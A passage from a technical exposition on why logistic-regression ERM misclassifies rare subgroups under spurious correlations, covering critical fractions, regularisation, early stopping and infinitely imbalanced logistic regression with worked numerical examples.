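| 13% | 90° | 4.00 | 2.00 | nearly 100% |

The critical fraction α*, below which ERM misclassifies more than half of the rare subgroup, is 0.37% here. It depends strongly on R. Including the noise in the loss raises α* only slightly at s = 0.25, to 0.38%, but raises it to about 0.60% at s = 1. Noise leaves more dominant examples close to the boundary, where the loss is steeper, so the dominant subgroup has a stronger effect against turning the boundary.

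Accuracy changes abruptly even though the normal turns gradually. It rises from 10% to 90% as the rare fraction grows from 0.22% to 0.62%, less than a threefold increase. The rare centre has to move only 0.64 units relative to the boundary for this to happen, because most of the subgroup lies within a fraction of a unit of its centre. With s = 0.05, the same change happens between about 0.34% and 0.41%. A measured accuracy near 50% can therefore also mean that α is close to α*, in which case a modest number of extra rare examples would improve accuracy a great deal.

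Beyond the switch, turning the boundary further takes much more data. Moving the normal from 60° to 70° requires raising α from 0.24% to 0.84%, but moving it from 80° to 90° requires raising α from 3.2% to 13%. As the boundary turns, rare examples become confidently correct and their slopes weaken, while the boundary gets closer to the dominant examples and their slopes strengthen.

Wang and Wang found a similar pattern for the linear classifier with the highest training accuracy. Their upper bound on how fast test accuracy can change with the rare fraction α is proportional to 1/(α(1 − α)), so it allows very steep changes when α is small. The bound doesn't prove that such changes occur, but the accuracies they measured on Waterbirds rose quickly at first and then levelled off as α increased.

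Their classifier can also jump from one solution to another, which logistic regression cannot do. When the spurious feature is much more separable than the core one and the rare fraction is close to zero, several different classifiers can tie for the highest accuracy, and a tiny change in the data could then make a different one the best. The logistic loss in our example has one best w for each α, and that w moves continuously as α changes, though the switch can be steep.

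### Subgroups with different spreads

Real features rarely have round noise. A covariance matrix Σ records the variance of each feature and how the features vary together, and the variance of the score is then wᵀΣw. The accuracy formula becomes

Φ(w·b/√(wᵀΣw)).

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, derive this formula for arbitrary subgroup shares and add a constant term to the classifier, which matters when the two labels do not mirror each other. Their main theoretical example is a tie, with both features at a separability of 2. In that example, accuracy on the rare subgroup is 92.1% when the training subgroups are equal in size and approaches 50% as the rare subgroup's share approaches zero.

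Non-round noise also changes the direction that ERM chooses. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, show that without regularisation and with the rare subgroups almost absent, w points along Σ⁻¹a, which gives less weight to noisier features. The limit is then

rare accuracy → Φ(aᵀΣ⁻¹b/√(aᵀΣ⁻¹a)),

and the sign of aᵀΣ⁻¹b replaces the sign of a·b.

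Changing the noise can move an example from one case to another. In the 2020 example with s = 1, doubling the standard deviation of the noise on x₁, the spurious feature, while leaving x₂ alone gives aᵀΣ⁻¹b = −16/4 + 8 = 4. The limiting accuracy on the rare subgroup then rises from 8% to 81%. The spurious feature still has the wrong sign throughout the rare subgroup, but is now so noisy that ERM relies mainly on x₂.

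That calculation requires R to be at least 8.3, so that the bound has no effect. When R is smaller, w points along (Σ + cI)⁻¹a, where I is the identity matrix and c is a positive number that becomes large when R is small. Adding cI has the same effect on w as making the noise rounder, and turns w back towards a. At R = 1, the rare subgroup's limiting accuracy is a little under 40%, so strong regularisation brings it back below chance in this example. The limit depends on R unless the dominant subgroup's noise is round.

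These formulas assume all subgroups have the same covariance. Park and colleagues defend the assumption by citing research on deep networks' learned features, where differences between groups were small compared with the structure they shared. Measurements by LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, suggest the differences are at least systematic. They trained image and text models on four standard datasets and measured the spread of each subgroup's features in its widest direction. Within each label, the rare subgroup's spread was at least as large as the common one's, except in a single training run for one label.

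In the limit, only the dominant subgroup determines w, so it is easy to let the covariances differ. The rare subgroup's covariance appears only in the denominator of the accuracy formula. It does not affect which side of the boundary the rare centre is on, so it does not change which of the three cases applies, but a wider spread brings accuracy closer to 50%. In the 2020 example with s = 1 for the dominant subgroup, doubling the rare subgroup's spread raises its limiting accuracy from 8% to 24%. In the swapped version of the example from Garg and colleagues, where the rare centre is on the correct side, doubling the spread lowers the limiting accuracy from 91% to 75%.

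LaBonte and colleagues suggest that a wider spread may worsen the accuracy gap between subgroups, and found that the label whose subgroups differed more in spread usually had the larger gap. By this formula, a wider spread worsens the gap only if the rare centre is on the correct side. Also, only the spread along w affects accuracy, and the widest direction may be very different from w. *Balanced Data, Imbalanced Spectra* (2024) gives a related result for whole classes with equal amounts of data. As the signal grew stronger in certain directions, accuracy improved faster for the class with less variance in those directions.

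## Why the failure depends on regularisation

In the 2020 example with R = 1, ERM misclassifies most of the rare subgroup when the rare fraction is below 0.37%. Halving R raises this threshold to 4.9%, and doubling R lowers it to 0.0017%.

### A formula for the critical fraction

We assume that a·b is negative and ignore the noise. At the critical fraction α*, the rare centre lies on the boundary, so w is perpendicular to b. The rare score is then zero, and the loss on a rare example has a slope of size σ(0) = 1/2. When w has length R, the dominant score is Rd, where d is the length of the part of a perpendicular to b. The loss on a dominant example therefore has a slope of size σ(−Rd).

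Now turn w slightly towards b. The rare score rises at a rate of ‖b‖, and the dominant score falls at a rate of |a·b|/‖b‖. At the minimum of the average loss, the two effects cancel:

α* · (1/2) · ‖b‖ = (1 − α*) · σ(−Rd) · |a·b|/‖b‖.

Rearranging gives

α*/(1 − α*) = 2σ(−Rd) · |a·b|/‖b‖².

In the 2020 example, a·b = −8 and ‖b‖² = 20. The component of a that is perpendicular to b is (2.4, 4.8), so d = 5.37 and the right-hand side is 0.8σ(−5.37R). The last two columns of the table give the scores ERM produces when the rare fraction is 0.1%, with w rescaled to length 1.

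| Norm bound R | Critical fraction α* | Dominant score | Rare score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.9% | 5.66 | −1.38 |
| 1 | 0.37% | 5.60 | −0.78 |
| 2 | 0.0017% | 4.63 | 1.28 |
| 5 | about 2 in a trillion | 3.69 | 2.29 |
| 10 | practically zero | 3.32 | 2.61 |

The critical fraction falls this fast because increasing R shrinks the slope for a dominant example roughly like exp(−Rd), while the slope for a rare example on the boundary stays at 1/2. Once R is about 1, each further increase of 1 in R divides α* by about 214. The formula also gives the R needed to classify a subgroup of a given size correctly. This is about 1.2 for a subgroup that makes up one in a thousand of its label, and only 3.8 for one that makes up one in a billion.

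At the other extreme, as R approaches zero, every score approaches zero and the loss has the same slope for every example. ERM's w then points along the average of the label-signed examples, (1 − α)a + αb. The threshold α* rises to 2/7, or 28.6%, so with very strong regularisation ERM misclassifies a subgroup that makes up a quarter of the examples with its label.

The effect of R depends on the scale of the features, because only the product Rd enters the formula. Multiplying every feature by ten has the same effect on α* as multiplying R by ten. Noise changes the formula only by replacing σ(−Rd) with the average of σ(−R × score) over the dominant subgroup. At R = 1 and s = 1, this average is about 0.0075, which gives the critical fraction of 0.60% reported earlier.

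### The same threshold with a penalty

Most software uses a penalty instead of a bound. Suppose we minimise the average loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖². At the minimum, the pull of the data on w must equal λw:

(1 − α) · σ(−w·a) · a + α · σ(−w·b) · b = λw.

At the critical fraction w·b = 0, and taking the product of both sides with b gives the same formula as before, with ‖w‖ in place of R. The length is now an outcome of training, though, and no longer a setting. Taking the product with w gives (1 − α*) · σ(−‖w‖d) · d = λ‖w‖, and combining the two results gives

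α* = 2λ‖w‖ · |a·b|/(d‖b‖²).

| Penalty λ | Length of w at the threshold | Critical fraction α* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 1.2% |
| 0.01 | 1.15 | 0.17% |
| 0.001 | 1.52 | 0.023% |
| 0.0001 | 1.91 | 0.0028% |

The length grows only like log(1/λ), so α* shrinks roughly in proportion to λ log(1/λ). Dividing λ by ten divides α* by seven or eight. α* therefore changes more gradually with a penalty than with a bound, but in both cases it approaches zero as the regularisation weakens.

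The effect of regularisation also depends on whether λ changes with the amount of data. If λ is fixed, the critical fraction α* does not depend on the number of examples, n. But adding (1/2)‖w‖² to the total loss instead of the average loss is the same as setting λ = 1/n. At n = 10,000, α* is then 0.0028%, or 0.28 of an example, so a single rare example is enough to bring the rare centre onto the correct side.

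In neural networks, this penalty is usually called weight decay. Sohoni and colleagues trained their ERM networks with values between 0.00001 and 0.001, and used 0.0001 for Waterbirds, where the smallest subgroup is 1% of the data. In the linear example, a penalty of 0.0001 would cause misclassification only in subgroups several hundred times rarer than that. The comparison is rough because a network's features have a different scale, but it suggests that weight decay alone does not explain ERM's poor accuracy on Waterbirds.

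### Is the bound only a convenience?

The norm bound affects which direction of w has the lowest loss. In the table above, raising R from 1 to 2 changes the rare score at α = 0.1% from −0.78 to 1.28 on the same data. In their proof, Sohoni and colleagues justify the bound by noting that changing the length of w does not change the decision boundary, and add that the bound is not necessary and only simplifies the analysis. The first claim is true of a given w, but the second does not follow from it.

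A data set is linearly separable if some linear classifier gets every training example right. For such data, *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* (Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, 2003) gives a condition on the loss under which regularised solutions approach a max-margin classifier as the regularisation vanishes, and shows that the logistic loss satisfies it. *Boosting as a Regularized Path to a Maximum Margin Classifier* (Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, 2004) proves the corresponding result for a bound on the sum of the absolute weights, which leads to a different notion of margin.

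This happens because the loss has an exponential tail, so the ratio between its slopes at two examples with different scores grows as w gets longer. If one example's score is 1 lower than another's when w has length 1, its slope is about e¹⁰ times as steep when w has length 10. When w is long enough, this ratio outweighs any fixed ratio of dominant to rare examples, and only the examples with the lowest scores still influence the direction of w. In the 2020 example without noise, the limit is the normal (−1, 4)/√17, which gives both subgroups a score of 2.91. The rare fraction α affects how quickly ERM approaches this limit, but the limit is the same for every α above zero.

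The tail of the loss determines how far the rare fraction stops mattering as regularisation weakens. Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*, studied convex losses that decrease to zero, including ones with much heavier tails than the logistic loss. They proved that, on separable data, if the bounded solutions settle on a direction as the bound grows, that direction classifies every training example correctly. With a heavy tail, though, the smallest score can still be small. For a loss that falls off like 1/score, the balance of slopes in the 2020 example at α = 0.1% gives a limiting rare score of about 0.24, compared with 2.91 for the logistic loss. The rare subgroup is classified correctly in both cases, but with the heavy tail it still loses most of its margin because it is rare.

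This is compatible with the earlier result that, with fixed noise, rare accuracy tends to Φ(a·b/(‖a‖s)) whatever R is, because normal noise makes the full distribution non-separable. The best w therefore stays finite even without a bound, and the critical fraction α* stays above zero, though it can be tiny. For s = 1 in the 2020 example, removing the bound lowers α* from 0.60% at R = 1 to about one in ten million.

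In the family of distributions that Sohoni and colleagues analysed, the noise shrinks along with α, and the critical fraction without a bound falls far faster than α. ERM without the bound would therefore classify the rare subgroup almost perfectly as α goes to 0, the opposite of their result. Their formal claim still holds because it specifies a *regularised* logistic loss, but their remark that the bound is unnecessary is wrong.

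All of this assumes few features and many examples. Puli and colleagues showed that with many noisy features, even the max-margin classifier can favour the spurious feature.

### Stopping early acts like a bound

In practice nobody trains forever, and gradient descent that starts from w = 0 has only a short w when it stops. Soudry and colleagues worked out how the length grows on separable data. After t steps,

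w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder that grows much more slowly,

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1. It points in the max-margin direction. In the 2020 example without noise, ŵ = (−1, 4)/12, which has length 0.34. Late in training, doubling the number of steps therefore adds only about 0.24 to the length of w.

The weight vector's direction converges just as slowly. For almost all data sets, its distance from the max-margin direction shrinks like 1/log t, while the training loss shrinks like 1/t. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts the weight vector's endless growth with linear regression, which has exact solutions of finite length.

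*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares early stopping with adding a penalty. Gradient descent with step size η, stopped after t steps, corresponds to a penalty of λ = 1/(ηt). The paper proves that, for any smooth convex loss and a small enough step size, the early-stopped and penalised weight vectors are at most 45° apart and the ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415.

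A 45° guarantee is too loose to determine whether the rare subgroup is classified correctly in the 2020 example, where turning the normal by 18.4° takes that subgroup from failure to the boundary. Gradient descent and the penalty formula actually agree much more closely. In a numerical run of gradient descent with small steps at α = 0.1%, the rare score starts negative and turns positive when ηt reaches about 170, compared with the formula's prediction of 186. At α = 0.01%, the formula predicts about 2,500, which means about 13 times as much training for a subgroup ten times rarer. Wu and colleagues proved that the distance between the gradient descent and penalty paths goes to zero as training continues if the examples with the lowest score span the data, as a and b do here.

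A developer watching the overall accuracy and loss would have little reason to keep training. After the first step, the classifier gets every dominant example right, so its accuracy is 99.9%, and it stays at that level until ηt is about 170. By then the average loss has fallen from 0.693 to about 0.001, and most of the remaining loss comes from the rare examples.

Early stopping also has advantages. Wu and colleagues studied data with more features than examples and noisy labels generated by a logistic model. With a well-chosen stopping time, the expected logistic loss on new data approaches the lowest possible value as the training set grows. If training continues indefinitely, that loss goes to infinity. They also found a class of problems where any classifier that fits every training label needs exponentially many examples to get close to the best error rate, while early stopping needs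 only polynomially many. Their data had no subgroups, however, and a stopping time chosen for average performance need not be late enough for a rare one. In the noiseless 2020 example, every extra step after the rare centre crosses the boundary helps that subgroup.

### Why the spurious weight fades so slowly

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, isolated the effect of early stopping in an even simpler setting. Their first feature always equals the label. The second is spurious. It takes the values +B and −B, and its sign matches the label in a fraction 1 − α of the examples. The label-signed means are a = (1, B) for the examples where the sign matches and b = (1, −B) for the rest. The max-margin normal is (1, 0), so the spurious feature has zero weight for every α above zero.

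Gradient descent still gives the spurious feature weight. Let w₁ and w₂ be the weights on the two features. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the ratio of their contributions to the score, w₂B/w₁, lies between two bounds at a late time t, up to constant factors:

lower bound: log[(2 − α)/(1 + √(α(1 − α)))]/log t

upper bound: log[(1 − α)/α]/log t.

Both bounds are zero at α = 1/2, where there is no spurious correlation, and both increase as α falls. The theorem also covers many label-related features, provided they have the same distribution in the dominant and rare training examples. It assumes infinitely small steps and the exponential loss exp(−score), whose tail matches that of the logistic loss.

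The first few updates cause this. When w = 0, every example has the same slope, so the first update points along the average of the examples, each multiplied by its label. The spurious component of this average is (1 − α)B − αB = (1 − 2α)B, which is nearly B when α is small. ERM under a very small norm bound gives a solution in the same direction as this first update. Later updates would correct the direction, but by then most examples have high scores and small slopes, so the correction takes exponentially long.

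For B = 1, the equations have an exact solution:

dominant score = w₁ + w₂ = log(1 + 2(1 − α)t)

rare score = w₁ − w₂ = log(1 + 2αt).

The spurious weight w₂ is half the difference between these. It levels off at (1/2) · log[(1 − α)/α] and never decreases, but w₁ keeps growing, so the ratio w₂/w₁, given in the table, falls.

| Rare fraction α | t = 100 | t = 10,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
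| 10% | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 0.1% | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.31 |

At a rare fraction of 0.1%, even ten thousand times more training only reduces the ratio from 0.93 to 0.31. (Nagarajan and colleagues also give bounds for the logistic loss, but the upper one has (1 − α)/α upside down, which would make it negative.)

Weight decay has been suggested as a remedy because it speeds up convergence to the max-margin classifier. It does so only if the penalty goes to zero; a fixed penalty generally leads to a different solution, as Soudry and colleagues point out. In the example with B = 1 and α = 1%, a fixed λ of 0.01 leaves the ratio at about 0.64 however long training lasts, whereas plain gradient descent reduces it to 0.30 by t = 10,000.

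### Changing the shares without changing the geometry

Duplicating training examples directly tests this account. A copy adds weight to the average loss but leaves the set of distinct points unchanged, so the max-margin classifier stays the same. Any change in what gradient descent learns must then come from the subgroup's share of the data and the limited training time. Nagarajan and colleagues call such an imbalance of counts a *statistical skew*. They distinguish it from a geometric skew, in which one subgroup is harder to separate than the other using the label-related features alone.

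Their first test used 30,000 images of handwritten digits, with the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. They made two copies of every image and added a second colour channel that was either entirely on or entirely off. In one copy this channel agreed with the label, and in the other it disagreed. These 60,000 images were the control set. For the skewed set, they duplicated the agreeing images until they outnumbered the others ten to one, which gave 330,000 images. A second test used 5,000 photographs from ten classes, with coloured lines as the spurious feature. By their own counts, the ratio in this test was closer to nine to one.

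In both tests, the network trained on the skewed set lost more accuracy when the strength of the spurious feature or its relation to the label changed. The skewed sets were larger, so the same number of passes over the data meant between five and ten times as many updates. Under the linear theory, more updates should have reduced the reliance on the spurious feature, so their size is unlikely to explain the result.

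The evidence is less clear for networks than for linear classifiers, where duplicating examples provably doesn't change the classifier that training converges to. In the test with photographs, even the network trained on the control set was somewhat sensitive to the coloured lines. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect this has to do with how networks learn features. They also trained a linear classifier on obesity data, using two sets of 500 examples in which the dominant subgroup made up 75% or 85%. After 10,000 passes, far more than it took to fit every example, the weight on the spurious feature was still shrinking towards its final value, and it was shrinking more slowly with the 85% set.

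### Relying on a feature and getting the subgroup wrong

None of these results alone shows that ERM misclassifies most of the rare subgroup. In the exact solution for B = 1, the classifier relies heavily on the spurious feature but still gets every rare example right, because the rare score log(1 + 2αt) is positive at every time t > 0. Here a·b = 1 − B² = 0, and in this case rare accuracy tends to chance when there is noise.

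If we raise B to 2, a·b becomes −3. The first step of gradient descent then gives the rare subgroup a negative score whenever α is below 37.5%, and later steps have to make that score positive before the subgroup is classified correctly. The max-margin classifier and the strength of the correlation are the same for both values of B.

In this setting the rare score is w₁ − w₂B. A classifier relies on the spurious feature if w₂ is above zero, but misclassifies the rare centre only if w₂B exceeds w₁, that is, if the ratio in the theorem is greater than 1. Puli and colleagues use the same threshold in their linear model, where accuracy on the rare subgroup is at most 50% once the spurious feature contributes more than the feature that determines the label.

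In the 2020 example, a range of boundaries also rely on the spurious feature without misclassifying any of the four centres. At R = 2 and α = 0.1%, ERM's normal is at about 80°, so the weight on x₁ is still positive, and all four centres are on the correct side. The rare subgroup's score is 1.28, and the dominant subgroup's is 4.63. Relying on the spurious feature has removed most of the rare subgroup's safety margin, so noise that would hardly affect the dominant subgroup could push many rare examples across the boundary.

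If reversing a spurious feature lowers accuracy from, say, 99% to 85%, the experiment therefore shows that the model relies on the feature. It would show that the rare subgroup's centre is on the wrong side of the decision boundary only if accuracy fell below 50% on examples where the feature disagrees with the label.

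## Why a rare subgroup is a different problem from a rare label

A common remedy for poor accuracy on rare cases is to move the decision threshold. The linear classifiers so far predict +1 when w·x is above zero. Replacing zero with another number t shifts the boundary without rotating it. This works well when a whole label is rare, but no value of t fixes the problem in the 2020 example.

When the rare fraction is very small, ERM's w points along (1, 1)/√2. The labels then alternate when the four centres are sorted by their output w·x.

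| Group | Output w·x at the centre | Thresholds that classify the centre correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Label −1, dominant | −5.66 | above −5.66 |
| Label +1, rare | −1.41 | below −1.41 |
| Label −1, rare | 1.41 | above 1.41 |
| Label +1, dominant | 5.66 | below 5.66 |

The rare group of label +1 needs a threshold below −1.41 and the other rare group needs one above 1.41, so no single threshold works for both. A threshold of −3.5 puts the first group on the correct side and leaves the other on the wrong side. When there is little noise, this raises overall accuracy from 1 − α to 1 − α/2, so a developer who tunes the threshold on overall accuracy would see an improvement. But worst-subgroup accuracy does not improve, and with a noise level of s = 1 it drops from 8% at t = 0 to less than 0.0001%.

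The same holds for any w in this example. The two rare centres have outputs w·b and −w·b, so a threshold can classify both correctly only if w·b is positive, in which case a threshold of zero already does.

Two thresholds would work, 3.54 where the hidden attribute Z₁ is +1 and −3.54 where it is −1. But choosing between them requires knowing Z₁ for every new example, just as Kina and Petersen's rescaling required knowing whether each patient had a drain.

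### When the whole label is rare

Suppose instead that there are no subgroups. A single feature is normal with standard deviation 1, centred at 0 for the common label and at 3 for the rare one, and the rare label makes up a share p of all examples. Logistic regression now needs an intercept, the constant that earlier sections left out. With plenty of data and no regularisation, it learns the true log-odds of the rare label:

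3x − 4.5 + log(p/(1 − p)).

The share p appears only in the constant. At p = 50% the boundary is at x = 1.5, and accuracy is 93% on both labels. At p = 0.1% the boundary moves to 3.8 and accuracy on the rare label falls to 21%. At p = one in a million, accuracy on the rare label is about 0.1%. It falls towards zero as p shrinks, just as it does for the rare subgroup in the 2020 example, but here moving the boundary back to 1.5 restores 93% accuracy on both labels. With the boundary there, 7% of the common examples become false alarms.

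This calculation relies on two normal distributions with equal spread. Owen (2007), in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, proved a more general result. Owen kept a fixed set of n rare examples and let the number of common examples, N, grow without limit. The model gives an example the probability σ(k + β·x) of having the rare label, where k is the intercept and β is the vector of slopes, which plays the part of w. As N grows, k goes to minus infinity, roughly like −log N, while β converges to the solution of

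x̄ = E₀[x · exp(β·x)] / E₀[exp(β·x)].

Here x̄ is the mean of the rare examples and E₀ is an average over the common label's distribution. The right-hand side is the mean of the common label's points, each weighted by exp(β·x). Statisticians call this weighting exponential tilting, and β is the tilt that makes the weighted mean equal x̄.

The equation follows from setting the gradient of the loss to zero, which makes the contributions of the two labels equal and opposite. Ignoring sign, each example contributes x times the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. Once k is very negative, this probability is nearly 1 for every rare example, wherever it lies, so the rare examples contribute n · x̄ in total. For a common example the probability is about exp(k + β·x), so the common examples contribute N · exp(k) · E₀[x · exp(β·x)]. The same condition for the intercept is n = N ·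 exp(k) · E₀[exp(β·x)], and dividing the equation for the weights by this one gives Owen's equation.

Owen's theorem has two conditions. The common label's distribution must surround x̄, meaning that in every direction some fixed share of it lies beyond x̄ by some fixed distance. Its tails must also be light enough for the averages to be finite. In Owen's example where the first condition fails, the common examples are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the rare ones are at 0.5 and 2, so x̄ is 1.25, which no tilt can reach. The slope was still growing at N = 100,000. In the example where the second condition fails, the common examples come from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are very heavy, and the slope shrank to zero.

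If the common label is normal with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ, tilting moves its mean to μ₀ + Σβ, so the solution is

β = Σ⁻¹(x̄ − μ₀).

In Owen's numerical check, the examples with the common label had a standard normal distribution and there was one rare example at x = 1, so the slope's limit is 1. The fitted slope was 1.57 with 10 common examples, 1.07 with 100 and 1.0003 with 100,000. Over the same range, the intercept fell from −3.2 to −12.0.

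In the limit every predicted probability goes to zero, so the default rule never predicts the rare label. But the ratio of two examples' probabilities tends to exp(β·(x′ − x)), so the model still ranks examples. On average, it gives the rare label's examples a higher output β·x than the common label's. In the normal case, the difference is (x̄ − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x̄ − μ₀), which is positive unless the means coincide. A lower threshold can therefore recover rare examples, as far as the overlap between the labels allows. A rare subgroup has no such guarantee, because w·b can be negative.

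### A subgroup inside a rare label

Owen's equation depends on the rare examples only through their mean, x̄, so replacing them all with a single example at x̄ gives the same slopes in the limit of infinite imbalance. Owen tried this on 29,812 chemical compounds, of which 608 (about 2%) were active against a target. Although 2% is far from that limit, the model's outputs after the replacement had a correlation of 0.9999 with the original ones. This was an easy case because the active and inactive compounds overlapped heavily. Owen (2010), in slides also titled *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, moved the active compounds further away in steps and reported that the fit still depended only on their mean.

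If the rare label is one tight cluster, its mean describes it well. If it has subgroups, one of them can disappear. Let the common label be normal with mean (0, 0) and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Let 90% of the rare label lie around (3, 0) and 10% around (−1, 2). Then

x̄ = 0.9 × (3, 0) + 0.1 × (−1, 2) = (2.6, 0.2),

and β is also (2.6, 0.2). The output β·x is 0 at the centre of the common label, 7.8 at the centre of the large subgroup and −2.6 + 0.4 = −2.2 at the centre of the small one. The small subgroup thus ranks below the average common example.

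If both subgroups have the same spread as the common label, a threshold of 3.9, halfway between the common label and the large subgroup, correctly classifies 93% of each but only 1% of the small subgroup. To catch half of the small subgroup, the threshold would have to drop to −2.2, which would wrongly flag 80% of examples with the common label.

A linear model with slopes proportional to (1, 2) does better. In that direction, both subgroups lie 1.34 standard deviations above the common label's centre, and a threshold halfway between gives 75% accuracy on all three groups. The AUC for telling the small subgroup from the common label is 0.83 in this direction and 0.28 in the direction fitted by logistic regression. The failure therefore comes from imbalance rather than inherent difficulty, although this example is harder than the 2020 one.

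If the small subgroup makes up a fraction α of the rare label, its output is −3(1 − α) + 5α. This exceeds the common label's average only when α is above 37.5%. That is a very high threshold, and it has the same form as the 2/7 threshold in the 2020 example under extremely strong regularisation. In both cases, all the examples involved have equal influence, so a misclassified subgroup gets no extra influence to make up for its small size.

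Owen expected logistic regression to do worse when the rare examples form well-separated clusters in different directions, and he suggested fitting one model per cluster and pooling the predictions. Li, Adams and Bellotti (2017), in *Issues using Logistic Regression for Highly Imbalanced data*, tested this with 10,000 common examples around (0, 0) and 100 rare ones, half around (0.75, 0.75) and half around (−0.75, −0.75). The mean of the rare examples is close to (0, 0), so ordinary logistic regression gave slopes close to zero and an AUC of 0.503. Splitting the rare label into its two clusters raised the AUC to 0.684.

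The misclassification in their example has a different cause from the one above. Their two clusters lie on opposite sides of the common label, so both can't score higher than it along any single direction. This makes the problem inherently hard for one linear classifier, and splitting the label helps because it produces a richer model. In the earlier example, with (3, 0) and (−1, 2), one linear classifier could have classified both subgroups correctly.

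Li, Bellotti and Adams (2019), in *Issues Using Logistic Regression with Class Imbalance*, showed that the dependence on the mean also holds for weighted and penalised logistic regression. Giving every rare example the same extra weight does not change x̄, but giving extra weight only to the small subgroup would move x̄ towards that subgroup.

### Which losses have the same limit

The slope depends only on x̄ because the logistic loss's pull on an example never exceeds 1. Glasserman and Li (2021), in *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance*, sorted a broad family of losses by how fast the pull on a rare example grows as its output u = k + β·x goes to minus infinity. If the pull grows more slowly than exponentially, the limit is the same as Owen's. If it grows like exp(−gu), for some g between 0 and 1, the limiting β instead makes the mean of x under the common label, weighted by exp((1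 − g)β·x), equal to the mean under the rare label, weighted by exp(−gβ·x). Rare examples with low outputs then count for more, and the limit depends on the whole set of rare examples, not only on x̄. The loss behind AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak classifiers, has g = 1/2.

The table applies this equation to the example above, with many rare examples and the same spread in every group. The last two columns give each subgroup's distance above the common label's centre, in standard deviations of the common label's output.

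| Loss | Slopes β | Large subgroup | Small subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (g = 0) | (2.60, 0.20) | 2.99 | −0.84 |
| AdaBoost (g = 0.5) | (1.34, 0.83) | 2.55 | 0.20 |
| g = 0.9 | (1.07, 0.96) | 2.23 | 0.59 |

The AdaBoost loss brings the small subgroup just above the average common example, and a steeper loss moves it further up, though the large subgroup does somewhat worse. Glasserman and Li compared such losses on US mortgages from 2003 to 2013, setting each threshold to catch 99% of defaults in the training data. In all eleven years, the loss with g = 0.9 correctly cleared more of the non-defaulting loans than logistic regression did, by 0.6 to 9.2 percentage points. Glasserman and Li did not break the defaults down by subgroup, so the gain may not come from moving a small subgroup up.

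Some losses designed for imbalanced data are still subject to the limit. In *Ultra-imbalanced classification guided by statistical information*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2024) simulated two labels in a ratio of 1 to 500, each made of two clusters. Focal loss and poly loss, two modified versions of the logistic loss, gave the same line as the logistic loss. Jin, Wang and colleagues also proved that with squared loss the limiting direction ignores the rare label's spread, even with unlimited data from both labels.

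Sei (2013), in *Infinitely imbalanced binomial regression and deformed exponential families*, showed that the probit model, which replaces the logistic function σ with Φ, has the same limiting form as the logistic model, whereas a model based on the Cauchy distribution does not. He proved this for the models but only conjectured it for the fitted slopes. In his simulation, after 100,000 examples, the logistic slope had reached the limit of 1.23, but the probit slope was still 1.56.

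A penalty changes the length of the slope vector β. In simulations by Li, Adams and Bellotti, the slopes went to zero as the label became rarer, and they conclude in their slides that the penalised model makes almost no use of the data. That conclusion is too pessimistic for a penalty on the squared length. If λ is fixed relative to the average loss, β becomes approximately (p/λ)(x̄ − μ₀), where p is the rare label's share. β shrinks with p but keeps its direction, so the ranking is preserved. A penalty on the absolute weights does set every slope to exactly zero once p is small enough, and then no threshold can separate the labels.

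### How rarity affects the variance of the slopes

The slopes in Owen's limit depend on x̄, which varies from one sample of rare examples to another. If the total number of examples stays fixed while a label becomes rarer, x̄ is an average over fewer examples. Faletto and Bien (2023), in *Predicting Rare Events by Shrinking Towards Proportional Odds*, assumed the logistic model is correct and proved that, in large samples, the variance of each slope is at least 1/(C · T · p_max). Here T is the total number of examples, p_max is the highest probability of the rare label at any x, and C depends on the scale of the features. The bound grows without limit as the label becomes rarer.

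In *The Limit Imbalanced Logistic Regression by Binary Predictors*, Runge (2017) measured the effect by simulating data sets of 100,000 examples in which one slope had a true value of 0.25. The standard deviation of its estimate was 0.030 with balanced labels and 0.528 at a ratio of 1,052 to 1, more than twice the slope. At that ratio the rare label had about 95 examples, down from 50,000 with balanced labels. That drop alone should increase the standard deviation 16-fold, close to the 18-fold increase Runge found.

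Even with the rare examples fixed, the random choice of common examples adds some variance. Goldman and Zhang (2022), in *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, derived it for large N. For one normal feature with standard deviation 1, it is

exp(z²) · (z² + 1)/N,

where z is the distance from the common label's mean to x̄. The exponential appears because the tilt puts most of its weight on the few common examples near x̄. At z = 3, bringing the standard deviation down to 0.1 takes about 8 million common examples. (They print a figure of roughly 10⁸, which does not follow from this formula.) In the example with two subgroups, z is 2.6, and the same precision along β takes about 700,000.

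Adding examples of the common label reduces this second source of variance but not the first. Park (2026), in *Zero-Complement Extrapolation*, notes that with only three or five rare examples, the error in x̄ distorts the direction of the slopes, which changing the threshold cannot correct. A small subgroup makes this worse. If the subgroup makes up 10% of the rare label and the training set has 20 rare examples, there is a 12% chance that none of them belongs to it.

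## What changes with few examples and many features

In two dimensions, weak regularisation lets the model classify the rare subgroup correctly because it can fit a rare training example only by turning the boundary, which also puts new rare examples on the correct side. With more features than training examples, the model can also memorise the example. Every example has random details that no other example shares, such as the exact pattern of leaves behind one bird, and a weight vector can use those details to give that one example the right label. This brings the training error to zero but hardly affects predictions on new examples.

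A model with enough parameters to fit every training example exactly is called overparameterised. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) compares ERM with and without example-specific features. Without them, ERM first learns the spurious feature and then, once it has fitted the dominant examples, moves the boundary towards the core feature, which determines the label. With them, it memorises the rare examples instead, and the boundary does not move far enough to classify new rare examples correctly.

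### The price of memorising an example

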